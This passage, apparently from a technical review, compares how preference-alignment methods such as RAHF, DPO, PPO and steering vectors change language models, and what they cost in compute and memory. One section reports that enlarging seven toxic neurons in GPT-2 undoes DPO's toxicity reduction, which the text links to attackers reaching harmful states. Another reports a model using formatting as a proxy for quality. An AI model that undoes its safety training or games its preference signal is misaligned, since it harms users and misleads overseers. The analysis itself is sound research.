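These image generators differ greatly from chat models and were tuned with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. However, Meral and colleagues cite language-model experiments in which other researchers trained steering vectors on a mathematics reward and matched or nearly matched full reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. It is still unknown whether steering vectors can match full fine-tuning on general preference data.

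### Toxicity in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of what DPO changes, looks at toxic language. The researchers examined GPT2-medium, an old model with 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, before and after DPO, and later extended the work to Llama-2-7B.

Their analysis treats a feed-forward layer as a collection of neurons. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and the layer's output is

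$$\sum_i \sigma(h \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here, $\sigma$ is the network's activation function, not the logistic function in the DPO loss. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to a hidden state, and the neuron then adds the value to the residual stream.

Lee and colleagues looked for the neurons that promote toxic language. They first trained a linear probe on about 560,000 labelled online comments, and it classified 94 percent of held-out comments correctly. They then searched for value vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found that the closest ones raise the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's hidden states made the model's text less toxic.

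The DPO training data contained 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation normally and the dispreferred one with the toxicity probe steering its output. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The table gives the average toxicity of continuations of 1,199 provocative prompts, scored by an automatic classifier. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

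| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| GPT-2 minus one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| GPT-2 minus the probe vector | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| GPT-2 after DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| GPT-2 after DPO, seven toxic keys enlarged | 0.458 | 23.30 |

DPO more than halved toxicity while barely changing the weights. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic value vectors were still there. But the corresponding neurons were less active because DPO had shifted the hidden states that reached them. At layer 19, the hidden states for different prompts moved in a consistent direction, much as a steering vector would move them.

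Lee and colleagues traced the shift to many tiny changes in earlier layers, but most of the value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. This happens because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation, which reverses the direction of the change they contribute. If training moves an inactive neuron's value vector by (−0.02, 0) and its activation is −0.05, its contribution changes by (0.001, 0). Two thousand such neurons would together add (2, 0), even though no single weight had changed much.

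The last row of the table comes from an attempt to undo the training. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, and toxicity returned to its level before DPO. They conclude that DPO had bypassed the model's capacity for toxic text without removing it. This supports the argument behind circuit breakers, that preference training leaves harmful hidden states that an attacker can still reach.

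They describe the change to the keys as enlarging the regions of hidden-state space that trigger toxicity. But they define a neuron's region as the hidden states that give it a positive activation, and multiplying a key by ten only makes the neuron respond more strongly to the same hidden states. Some hidden states must therefore still have triggered these neurons after DPO, just more weakly.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), a later paper, disputes how much the toxic neurons matter. The experiment gave the toxic neurons in several pretrained models the activations they have after DPO, without changing the models' weights. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, this should have reproduced most of DPO's reduction in toxicity. It reproduced between 2.5 and 24 percent of the reduction, depending on the model.

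The two results are compatible. Turning up seven neurons can bring toxicity back even if turning them down was a small part of what DPO did. The capacity for toxic text evidently survived training, but the claim that DPO suppresses it mainly through a few identifiable neurons did not hold up.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the change is spread so thinly because the KL penalty discourages large departures from the original model. They also ask whether training only the bias terms would have the same effect as DPO. A model trained that way would differ from the original only by a set of steering vectors, so the experiment would show how much of DPO's effect on toxicity a fixed shift can produce.

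### Attention layers that help and hinder

Toxicity is a narrow target, and the neurons involved are easy to identify. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CAST, measured a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on a different task. In this task, which uses questions from ConFiQA, the model should follow the supplied passage over what it learned in training.

The measurement switches off one attention layer at a time:

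1. Run the model normally and record the score of the token that agrees with the passage minus the score of the competing token.
2. Replace one attention layer's output with zeros and record the same difference.
3. Subtract the second number from the first.

If the difference is 2.0 with the layer and 0.8 without it, the layer's effect is +1.2, so the layer raises the odds of the preferred answer. If the difference without the layer is instead 2.5, the effect is −0.5, and the layer lowers those odds. The difference is the same log-probability gap as in the DPO identity, so an effect of 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred token by about 2.7.

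Before DPO, layers pulled in both directions on nearly every question. In 283 of 300 cases, at least one layer had an effect above 0.5 and at least one other had an effect below −0.5. In selected cases, switching off a single attention head was enough to change the model's answer. Such opposition was also common in summarization but much rarer in film reviews, where it appeared in 28 of 300 inputs. (Each task had its own scale and threshold, so the counts are only roughly comparable.)

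DPO changed the effects of the 32 attention layers by an average of 1.00 in absolute value, and the mean effect changed sign in eight of them. Although DPO made the model much better at following the passage, 11 layers still had a negative mean effect after training, which means they worked against the preferred answer on average. For eight of these 11, the 95 percent interval lay entirely below zero.

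If DPO only added a constant vector $c$ to the final hidden state, it would not produce changes this large in the layers' effects. The gap would grow by $v \cdot c$ whether a layer was switched on or off, so the difference between the two, which is the layer's effect, would stay the same apart from small differences due to normalization. A constant shift at an early layer could still explain the observed changes, because later layers would process the shifted hidden states differently.

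The measurements have some weaknesses. Setting a layer's output to zero may make later layers behave in ways they don't in normal use. The effects of switching off layers one at a time may also not add up to the effect of switching off several at once. A sign change may be small, since a layer's effect can move from just below zero to just above it. Most importantly, Zhang and colleagues report these layer effects for DPO but for no other kind of fine-tuning. Further supervised training might also have reversed eight layers, in which case the reversals would be an effect of fine-tuning in general.

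### Style and honesty features

Neither study shows what DPO learns from broad preference data, where preferences depend on many qualities. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) examines this using sparse features, which are directions in a model's hidden states. There are usually far more features than the hidden state has dimensions, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognizable concept, such as bullet points or expressions of doubt.

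Ferrao and colleagues trained a small adapter on a preference objective. The adapter could only turn the model's internal features up or down, so the researchers could see which ones the training used. It relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting, and less on features for concepts such as honesty. They conclude that the model had learned to use good presentation as a proxy for quality.

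This fits earlier work, cited by Meral and colleagues, which found that alignment training mainly changes the stylistic tokens or the first tokens of an answer. It also fits the AlpacaEval judge's tendency to favour longer responses. But the adapter is a substitute for ordinary preference training. DPO can change any weight, including in ways that the available features describe poorly, so it might rely on style more or less than the adapter did.

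RAHF could easily have the same bias. If the preferred responses are better formatted, its difference vectors will encode that formatting, just as they would encode a systematic preference for length. Someone could check this by measuring how much of RAHF's average difference vector lies along known style features.

### The picture of RAHF's hidden states

There is much less evidence about what RAHF changes. Liu and colleagues present one plot of hidden states, made with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. It shows the last token of each text at layer 22, just above the layers that RAHF trains, for four models: the starting model, preferred-SFT, dispreferred-SFT and RAHF-Dual.

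Liu and colleagues call the step from the starting model to preferred-SFT the "good direction" and the step to dispreferred-SFT the "bad direction". RAHF is meant to learn a better direction from the difference between the two. They report that RAHF-Dual's points move in that better direction.

The method of drawing makes this hard to conclude. For each pair of points, t-SNE computes a number $p_{ij}$ that is high if the points are close neighbours in the original space. It then arranges the points on the page so that the corresponding numbers $q_{ij}$ for the drawing match as well as possible, by minimising

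$$\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Two points that are far apart have a $p_{ij}$ near zero and contribute almost nothing to the sum. The plot therefore preserves neighbourhoods fairly well, but the distance and direction between separate groups can be close to arbitrary. RAHF-Dual's points may lie beyond those of preferred-SFT in the plot even if its hidden states do not lie beyond them in the model. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their plot of DPO's shift by using the average shift as one of the axes.

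The inputs also differed. Three models received each text with the preferred instruction, while dispreferred-SFT received it with the dispreferred one, so the instruction could account for some or all of the distance between the "bad" points and the rest. Giving all four models the same instruction would have ruled this out.

Even an accurate plot of the shift would reveal little about its effects. RAHF's loss trains the adapter to move hidden states at several layers up to about layer 18, so a change four layers later is nearly inevitable. The plot can at most confirm that training moved the hidden states as intended. Testing whether the shift improves responses requires intervening on it. One way is the steering test proposed earlier, which uses RAHF's average difference vectors. Another is to remove the shift from the trained model while it runs and check whether the win rate falls.

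The experiments with different target layers come closer to a causal test, because moving the training target changed the win rate considerably. The choice of layer therefore matters during training, but these experiments don't show which parts of the finished model produce the improvement, or whether DPO's improvement comes from the same parts. The plot doesn't answer the second question either, since it includes neither DPO nor PPO.

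### An experiment that could settle the comparison

Comparing the methods properly would require the same causal measurements on RAHF, DPO and PPO models trained from one checkpoint. No one appears to have published this. The models from the RAHF paper are poorly suited to it because they differ in more than the method. Liu and colleagues updated all the weights for PPO, but used a rank-16 adapter for DPO and a rank-8 adapter for RAHF's final stage. They also used RAHF-Dual's good model as the reference model for DPO, and DPO training usually starts from its reference model.

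A better comparison would give all three methods the same starting model, preference pairs and adapter, and include preferred-SFT as a control. Each method would need several runs with different random seeds, since two DPO runs may differ from each other as much as DPO differs from RAHF. It would also help to compare the models at similar win rates, because otherwise a method could appear to change more inside the model only because it trained for longer.

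Researchers could then apply the tests already described. They could switch off attention and feed-forward layers one at a time to see whether the methods reverse the same layers and leave the same ones opposed. They could also replace each trained adapter with constant vectors to measure how much of its win rate a fixed shift can reproduce. They should find these vectors both by averaging the trained model's hidden-state differences and by fitting the vectors to its output, because averaging missed so much in the image models.

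If constant vectors recovered most of RAHF's gain but little of DPO's, the two methods would work differently, and RAHF would be close to steering in the strict sense. If they recovered about the same share of both gains, and both methods changed the same layers, training on hidden states would mainly be another way to produce the model that DPO produces. The results on toxicity and ConFiQA make similar mechanisms plausible for any method that stays close to its starting model, but neither study tested RAHF.

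## What each method costs to train and run

If training on hidden states and training with DPO produce much the same model, the compute each needs becomes a main reason to choose between them. Liu and colleagues set out to find a "computationally lighter" method, and they say RAHF takes less compute than reinforcement learning. They don't measure the saving, and they report no GPU-hours, running times or hardware. However, their appendix lists the settings for every method, which is enough for a rough estimate.

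### Counting passes through the model

A convenient unit of compute is one forward pass of the model over one text (a prompt with its response). When training updates all the weights, the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about 2 units, so training on one text takes about 3 in total. With LoRA, the backward pass takes only about 1 unit because it skips the gradients for the frozen weights, which brings the total to about 2.

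In these units, the methods in the RAHF paper work out as follows.

- **Preferred-SFT** trains on one response per pair for two epochs, which costs 2 × 3 = 6 units per pair.
- **DPO** first needs its reference model, which is the preferred-SFT model (6 units per pair). It then runs three epochs on two responses per pair, with 2 units for training the adapter and 1 for the reference model's probabilities. That adds 3 × 2 × 3 = 18.
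- **RAHF-Dual** fine-tunes two models at 6 units each, or 12 per pair. In the adapter stage, the good, bad and original models each process the text once, and training the adapter costs 2, so each example costs 5.
- **RAHF-SCIT** fine-tunes one model but needs the probability of both responses under both instructions, or four texts per pair. Two epochs cost 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 units, and the original model's probabilities for the KL penalty add 8. The adapter stage again costs 5 per example.
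- **PPO** needs a reward model, trained for three epochs on both responses (3 × 2 × 3 = 18 per pair). For each prompt, the policy then writes a response (1 unit), four models process it (4), and the policy and value model train on it (6). Two epochs cost 22 units per prompt.

Liu and colleagues don't give the sizes of the two parts of UltraFeedback they trained on, so the totals below assume 20,000 pairs in each.

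| Method | First stage | Later stage | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred-SFT | 6 × 20,000 | – | 120,000 |
| RAHF-Dual | 12 × 20,000 | 5 × 20,000 | 340,000 |
| DPO | 6 × 20,000 | 18 × 20,000 | 480,000 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 32 × 20,000 | 5 × 8,000 | 680,000 |
| PPO | 18 × 20,000 | 22 × 20,000 | 800,000 |

RAHF-Dual needs less than half as much computation as PPO. In practice, the gap is probably larger, because PPO's policy generates its responses one token at a time, and the hardware reads all the model's weights again for every token. RAHF-SCIT saves much less. It fine-tunes only one model, but its contrastive loss makes that fine-tuning take more computation than RAHF-Dual's two.

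RAHF-Dual also uses less compute than DPO here, but only because this DPO baseline was compute-heavy. One epoch of DPO that started from the shared model and used it as the reference would take 6 units per pair, or 120,000 in total, about a third of what RAHF-Dual uses. Whether it would have reached the same win rate is unknown. The claim that RAHF needs less compute therefore holds against PPO but not against DPO in general.

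The count treats all texts as equally long, which favors some methods slightly. RAHF's instructions add roughly 100 tokens to a text, while RAHF-Dual's adapter stage uses only the first 64 tokens of each response. A careful implementation could also stop most of the adapter-stage passes at the highest target layer, a little over halfway up the network.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

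At 2 bytes per weight, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB of memory. In a common setup, training adds 14 bytes for each trainable weight: 2 for a gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages used by the Adam optimizer. Full fine-tuning therefore adds 98 GB. A rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices of all 32 layers has only 4.2 million weights, so training it adds about 0.06 GB.

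| Training stage | Copies loaded | Weights (GB) | Gradients and optimizer (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred-SFT or reward model | 1 | 14 | 98 |
| DPO with LoRA | 1 or 2 | 14 or 28 | about 0.1 |
| PPO | 4 | 56 | 196 |
| RAHF-Dual, each fine-tuning | 1 | 14 | 98 |
| RAHF-Dual, adapter | 3 | 42 | about 0.1 |
| RAHF-SCIT, fine-tuning | 2 | 28 | 98 |
| RAHF-SCIT, adapter | 2 | 28 | about 0.1 |

These figures assume that all of PPO's models have 7 billion parameters. They leave out the memory for intermediate results, which depends on batch size and text length. One copy of the model, with its adapter switched off, can also serve as RAHF's original model, and as DPO's reference model if DPO training started from that model.

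A developer can reduce the adapter stage to a single copy of the model by computing the difference vectors in advance and storing them on disk. RAHF-Dual uses 64 response tokens per text, five target layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. At 2 bytes per number, the vectors take 2.6 MB per text, or about 52 GB for 20,000 texts. SCIT uses up to 512 tokens per text, so its 8,000 texts could need as much as 168 GB. Storing the vectors saves GPU memory but little computation the first time, because the fine-tuned models still have to process every text.

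Using LoRA in the later stage doesn't lower RAHF's peak memory, which comes from the first stage. Fully fine-tuning one of RAHF-Dual's models takes at least 112 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU holds, so a developer must split the training across GPUs or move part of it elsewhere. If the first stage also used LoRA, the good and bad models would be two small adapters on one shared copy, and RAHF would need about as much memory as DPO with LoRA. Liu and colleagues did not test this version, and the difference vectors might be weaker if adapters learn less from the preference pairs.

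### Measured training times

Researchers have timed some of the methods that leave the weights frozen. La Cava and Tagarelli report that PaLRS took about 25 seconds to produce its mathematics vector for Llama 8B, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO. PaLRS was about 57 times faster than SimPO. For programming, the gap was roughly a thousandfold on some models.

A large gap is plausible, because PaLRS only runs the model forward over the responses from 100 pairs, while the DPO and SimPO runs used up to 10,000 pairs. The machine had eight 24 GB GPUs. The batch sizes imply that DPO used all eight, so its 2,444 seconds would be about 5.4 GPU-hours.

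However, La Cava and Tagarelli don't say that the 25 seconds include their grid search for the best settings. Each candidate needs a test on a set of problems, which can take longer than making the vector. If a developer tried every combination of ten seeds and five strengths at one minute per test, the search would take 50 minutes, longer than the DPO run. PaLRS would still need far less memory than full fine-tuning, but it would lose most of its time advantage.

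CAST has the same problem. Its finished edits contain between 256 and 16,384 trained numbers, compared with 4.2 million in the rank-8 adapter above, but Zhang and colleagues first had to find where to make them. For summaries with the LION model, they switched off each of the 32 attention layers in turn, selected eight, and then switched off each of the 256 heads in those eight layers. Including one run with nothing switched off, that makes 289 runs over 300 pairs of summaries, or 289 × 300 × 2 = 173,400 forward passes.

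They then trained an edit for each of 16 heads separately on 8,192 pairs, which means another 262,144 forward passes, each with a backward pass. Counting only forward passes, the total is about 436,000, more than the 340,000 units for RAHF-Dual in the earlier example, though the texts differ in length. The finished LION edit contains only 8,192 numbers, so its size doesn't indicate how much computation it took to produce.

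On the film-review task, which used the much smaller GPT-2-large, the whole process up to the final test took 2,448 seconds on an H100 GPU. Search and training took 2,343 seconds for BiPO and 2,410 for LoReFT. There is no comparable time for DPO because its models were already trained. All three methods took about 40 minutes on one GPU, which is little compute in absolute terms but more than their tiny parameter counts might suggest.

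RE-Control does not train the language model, and Kong and colleagues claim that it requires "significantly fewer resources" than fine-tuning. This is true of memory, since only the small value network needs gradients and an optimizer. It is less obvious for computation. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) reports that Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts from SHP to train the value network.

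With only one response per prompt, writing and scoring the responses would take about 698,000 units, roughly twice as many as RAHF-Dual in the example. If each response had 100 tokens, storing one hidden state of 4,096 numbers per token would take about 286 GB. A developer could presumably use fewer prompts, but how much that saved would depend on how well the value network learned from them.

### Preference data and tuning

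Human labels can cost more than GPU time, and the methods need very different amounts of them. PaLRS needs only 100 preference pairs for each vector, while CAST used between 240 and 8,192, depending on the task. RAHF needs the same kind of labeled data as DPO for its first stage, plus more unlabeled texts for the adapter. RE-Control's reward model is trained on preference pairs. For the dialogues, Kong and colleagues used a public reward model trained on a dataset with 161,000 training pairs, so they didn't have to pay for labels, but someone training for a new kind of preference would have to collect them first.

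Methods with small training sets can also require many evaluations outside training. Choosing CAST's heads for summarization took 3,840 test summaries per model (16 heads × 6 strengths × 40 posts). A language model compared each one with a human summary twice, once in each order, in addition to the manual review.

All the methods need some tuning, but the computation needed to try one more setting varies. Changing the strength of a finished steering vector requires no training, only another test. In RAHF, a new steering strength means training the adapter again, though not the first-stage models. If the difference vectors are stored, this takes RAHF-Dual about 3 units per example, or 60,000 in total. Trying a new value of $\beta$ for the DPO baseline means repeating its three epochs, which takes 360,000 units. The case for RAHF is therefore stronger for a developer who expects to try many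 strengths than a comparison of single runs suggests.

PPO takes the most resources to tune. It has separate learning rates for the policy and the value model, a KL coefficient and several limits on update size. Each new attempt uses 440,000 units in the example, even if the reward model stays the same.

### Running the finished model

Liu and colleagues list the adapter's extra parameters as a limitation of RAHF and suggest putting the difference vector directly into the model instead. Merging the adapter into the weights, as with LoRRA, already removes the extra parameters. The merged model has the same size and file format as the original, so it runs on the same software. The same applies to a DPO model trained with LoRA.

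Merging is less useful for a developer who serves several groups of users with different preferences. Ten merged models would take up 140 GB. One shared model with ten separate rank-8 adapters would take up just over 14 GB, though it would need slightly more computation per token. LoRA adapters therefore offer most of the advantage that La Cava and Tagarelli attribute to steering vectors, which is the ability to switch between preferences without storing several models.

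Adding a fixed vector requires only 4,096 additions per token, next to billions of operations for the model itself. RE-Control does much more, because it has to run the value network forward and backward several times before every token. Kong and colleagues, in the June 2024 preprint, give the total time for answering the dialogue test prompts:

| Method | Vicuna-7B (hours) | Falcon-7B (hours) |
|---|---|---|
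| Unsteered | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Prompt asking for helpful, harmless answers | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Fixed vector | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| RE-Control | 0.85 | 1.93 |
| Controlled decoding | 32.13 | 48.13 |

RE-Control took 42 percent longer than the unsteered model with Vicuna and nearly three times as long with Falcon, but it was still far faster than controlled decoding. The fixed vector appears to make Falcon faster, possibly just because the responses were shorter, so differences of about 0.1 hours probably mean little.

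The extra computation depends largely on the number of editing steps. Ashrafi and colleagues used 100 steps per token for Pref-CTRL. If the value network had 10 million weights, each step would take about 20 million multiplications for the forward and backward passes, and 100 steps would take 2 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 7 billion for the token itself, so the edit would add nearly 30 percent. The delay could be greater, because the steps must run one after another. Unlike training, editing is repeated for every response, so for a heavily used model the added computation eventually exceeds any saved in training.

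Run-time edits also require serving software, the program that answers users' requests, that lets the developer change hidden states at a chosen layer. For RE-Control, it must also compute gradients during generation. Software built for speed often supports neither, and customers of a service that returns only text cannot make such edits. A developer can avoid this problem by storing a fixed vector as a bias term, if the software supports one at that layer, or by merging CAST's all-position edits into the weights. Edits that apply only to the prompt still need special support, but they add no work once the model starts writing its response.

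## How well the results hold under noisy labels, stronger steering and new tasks

Liu and colleagues obtained RAHF's main results with a steering strength of 5 and a cleaned version of one preference dataset, UltraFeedback. Another developer might have more wrong labels, need a different strength, or want a behaviour that UltraFeedback barely covers. Liu and colleagues tested other strengths, but the evidence on wrong labels and new tasks has to come from related methods, many of which add a vector at run time instead of training an adapter.

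### Wrong preference labels

Liu and colleagues present RAHF partly as protection against noisy data, but they report no experiment with flipped labels, and the dataset they used has "cleaned" in its name. Their win rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the method handles noise.

The missing test is simple: swap the two responses in a random share of the pairs, train again, and see how far the win rate falls. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, did this for DPO and for reward models. They used Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and Reddit summaries, with GPT-5 comparing each response with one from the SFT model. To test a reward model, they had the SFT model write 20 responses and let the reward model pick one, so no reinforcement learning took place. The table gives win rates in percent:

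| Method, model and task | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B, dialogues | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogues | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B, dialogues | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
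| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogues | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

With 20 percent of the labels flipped, DPO lost 7.1 points on average and the reward models lost 4.4. This somewhat supports Liu and colleagues' view that a reward model protects the language model from bad labels. But the protection is modest, and on dialogues with Qwen the reward model lost more than DPO did. Full RLHF might also lose more points, because PPO can change a model's output more than choosing among 20 responses does.

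The first column doesn't represent clean data, because Wang and colleagues note that 20 to 40 percent of the pairs in real preference datasets are usually noisy. If 20 percent of the labels were already wrong, flipping a random 20 percent of all labels would correct some wrong ones and spoil some correct ones, leaving 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent wrong.

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, also flipped 20 percent of the pairs and found that DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell by 8.7 percent, close to the losses in the table. The win rate of their own variant fell by 2.9 percent. This variant penalizes individual tokens in the rejected response whose probability the policy raises unusually far above the reference model's. In a flipped pair, however, the rejected response is the better one, so it isn't obvious why this penalty should help.

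The loss that Wang and colleagues propose, UDPO, has a clearer explanation. It reduces the heavy weight that DPO gives to pairs the policy ranks against their labels. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the implicit rewards, UDPO minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the assumed share of wrong labels. Setting $a = 0$ gives back the DPO loss. If $\eta$ is 0.2, then $a$ is 0.25. For a pair that the policy ranks firmly against its label, with $\Delta = -3$, the weight is 0.95 under DPO (leaving out the factor $\beta$) but only 0.12 under UDPO, which largely ignores the pair.

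On dialogues with Llama, UDPO's win rate was 85.6 percent with 40 percent of the labels flipped, about the same as plain DPO's with no flips. The derivation assumes that every pair has one right answer, so it counts a physics teacher's preference for the technical explanation of the sky as an error. Developers also have to choose $a$ without knowing the true noise rate, although Wang and colleagues prove that guessing too high does no harm in theory. Even so, developers can probably get a good deal of protection against random errors by changing DPO's loss, without switching to a hidden-state method.

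It is unclear whether RAHF would do as well with noisy labels. Averaging over many examples should help if the errors have no common direction, because they then tend to cancel. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tested this for vectors applied at run time, using 800 contrastive pairs to compute each vector and 200 to test it. Random corruption had little effect, but mislabelled pairs made steering significantly worse for most behaviours. Mislabelled pairs do more harm because each one subtracts from the vector the difference that a correct pair adds.

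As calculated earlier, flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels shortens RAHF-Dual's difference vector to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its length. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, a steering strength of 5 should therefore have roughly the effect that 1 has on the original data. RAHF-Dual's win rate on AlpacaEval is 86.98 percent at a strength of 5 and 73.74 percent at 1, so it should lose about 13 points. DPO lost 16 to 19 points at that noise level in tests by Wang and colleagues. The two figures come from different models and tests, but they give little reason to expect RAHF to be far more robust than DPO.

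A developer could compensate by raising the steering strength, but that would also enlarge the random error in the vectors, which does not shrink along with the useful part. The low-rank adapter may filter out some of this error, but the DPO baseline used one too. RAHF's first stage instead fine-tunes all the weights directly on the wrong labels.

### Steering strength and the layers it acts on

RAHF's results depend heavily on the steering strength. Liu and colleagues tried three values:

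| Method | Strength ($\alpha$) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) | Six-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-Dual | 1 | 73.74 | 49.23 | 16.38 | 56.10 |
| RAHF-Dual | 5 | 86.98 | 52.14 | 15.16 | 56.58 |
| RAHF-Dual | 10 | 70.67 | 53.34 | 9.25 | 55.65 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 1 | 70.28 | 45.80 | 17.66 | 55.78 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 5 | 87.44 | 52.34 | 16.60 | 57.27 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 10 | 67.50 | 53.96 | 17.13 | 57.72 |

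DPO's win rate was 83.68 percent. At strengths of 1 and 10, both RAHF variants scored 10 to 16 points lower, and the better of the two at a strength of 1 only matched preferred-SFT. RAHF therefore beats DPO only in some range of strengths around 5. For RAHF-SCIT, linear interpolation between the three measurements gives an estimate of about 4.1 to 5.9, and a parabola through the same points gives about 3.3 to 7.4.

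In RAHF's favour, Liu and colleagues took the steering strength of 5 from Zou and colleagues' work on truthfulness, so they apparently did not pick it for its AlpacaEval score. The same setup also worked with Mistral-7B. But both models have about 7 billion parameters, and a developer with a very different model would have to search for a good strength again. They would also have to choose the target layers carefully, since RAHF-Dual did so badly with the late ones.

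The six-benchmark average can be a poor guide for choosing the steering strength. RAHF-SCIT's average is highest at a strength of 10, but its win rate there is 20 points lower than at 5. Five of the benchmarks score the probabilities of given answers, so their scores can hold steady even if the text the model writes gets worse. The sixth, GSM8K, requires written solutions. RAHF-Dual's GSM8K score fell sharply at a strength of 10, though RAHF-SCIT's did not.

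*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for this kind of rise and fall. Under the conditions of its framework, alignment increases linearly with the length of the steering vector, while helpfulness (the model's ability to perform basic tasks) falls with the square of the length. A short vector therefore improves alignment with little loss of helpfulness, but as the vector gets longer, the loss eventually exceeds the gain.

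A simplified calculation shows how both shapes can arise when a vector acts on the last hidden state. The log-odds between two tokens depend linearly on that state, so doubling the steering vector doubles the change in them. Now take an unrelated question to which the model gives the right answer with probability 0.8, with the other 0.2 spread over wrong answers. Suppose steering leaves the right answer's score alone, raises the scores of half the wrong answers (by probability) by $s$, and lowers the rest by $s$. The probability of the right answer becomes

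$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{s} + e^{-s}\right)}$$

This is 0.797 for $s = 0.2$ and 0.787 for $s = 0.4$. Doubling the shift makes the loss about four times as large, from 0.003 to 0.013. The raised and lowered scores nearly cancel while $s$ is small, but the exponential function gives the raised ones more influence as $s$ grows.

If steering at strength $\alpha$ brings a gain of $g\alpha$ and does damage of $c\alpha^2$, the best strength is $g/(2c)$, and at twice that strength the damage cancels the gain. The calculation assumes that steering affects unrelated answers more or less at random. A vector that consistently lowered the scores of right answers would do damage in proportion to its length, even at low strength. The calculation also ignores the later layers that process a vector added in the middle of the network.

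AlpacaEval judges alignment and text quality together, and RAHF's win rates on it rise and then fall, as the theory suggests. This is weak confirmation, because a parabola can pass through any three points. RAHF-SCIT's benchmark average also kept rising up to a strength of 10, although the theory predicts a loss of ability. The theory concerns injected vectors, whereas RAHF's strength only sets a training target that the adapter may not reach. The theory gives developers a reasonable basis for avoiding large values, but not for choosing a particular one.

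Text quality can decline abruptly when steering vectors are added at run time. *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, averaged the differences from 200 preference pairs and added the resulting vectors to seven middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At strengths of 0.3 and 0.6, the toxicity of the model's responses moved closer to that of the responses people preferred, although only the result at 0.6 was statistically significant. Perplexity rose from 7.7 without steering to 41 at a strength of 1.5 and 48,581 at 2.0, where the text degenerated into repetition. These strengths are not comparable with RAHF's because the vectors have different lengths.

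### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A method that works for general preferences may work less well for a specific behaviour. The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods on many such behaviours, using Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model has to include a given concept in its answer while following the user's instruction and writing fluently. A judge rates all three, and the overall score is their harmonic mean, so a method that forces the concept in but ruins the text scores close to zero. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, which included LoRA adapters. Most run-time methods did clearly worse.

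Wu and other researchers then narrowed the gap with reference-free preference steering (RePS), introduced in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025). Like BiPO, RePS trains an intervention on preference pairs to promote a concept in one direction and suppress it in the other, but it needs no reference model. The researchers used RePS to train steering vectors and LoRA adapters on Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters. It beat earlier steering methods at adding a concept, though prompting still worked better.

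Neither study included an adapter trained to match hidden states, and adding a concept is a much narrower task than writing better responses. But the strength of prompting points to a missing baseline in the RAHF experiments. Liu and colleagues had a detailed instruction for good behaviour, yet they don't report how the starting model performs when given only that instruction. If the prompt alone produced much of the improvement, the case for three stages of training would be weaker.

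Steering can also fail on some inputs even when it improves the average. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of a run-time vector varied widely between inputs, and that for some behaviours it was the opposite of what was intended on many of them. Part of the effect came from irrelevant features, such as which letter marked an answer. Vectors often still worked when the researchers changed the prompt, but not for several concepts. An adapter might be more reliable because it can respond differently to each input. Liu and colleagues could check this for RAHF by reporting how often the adapter turned a win on AlpacaEval into a loss.

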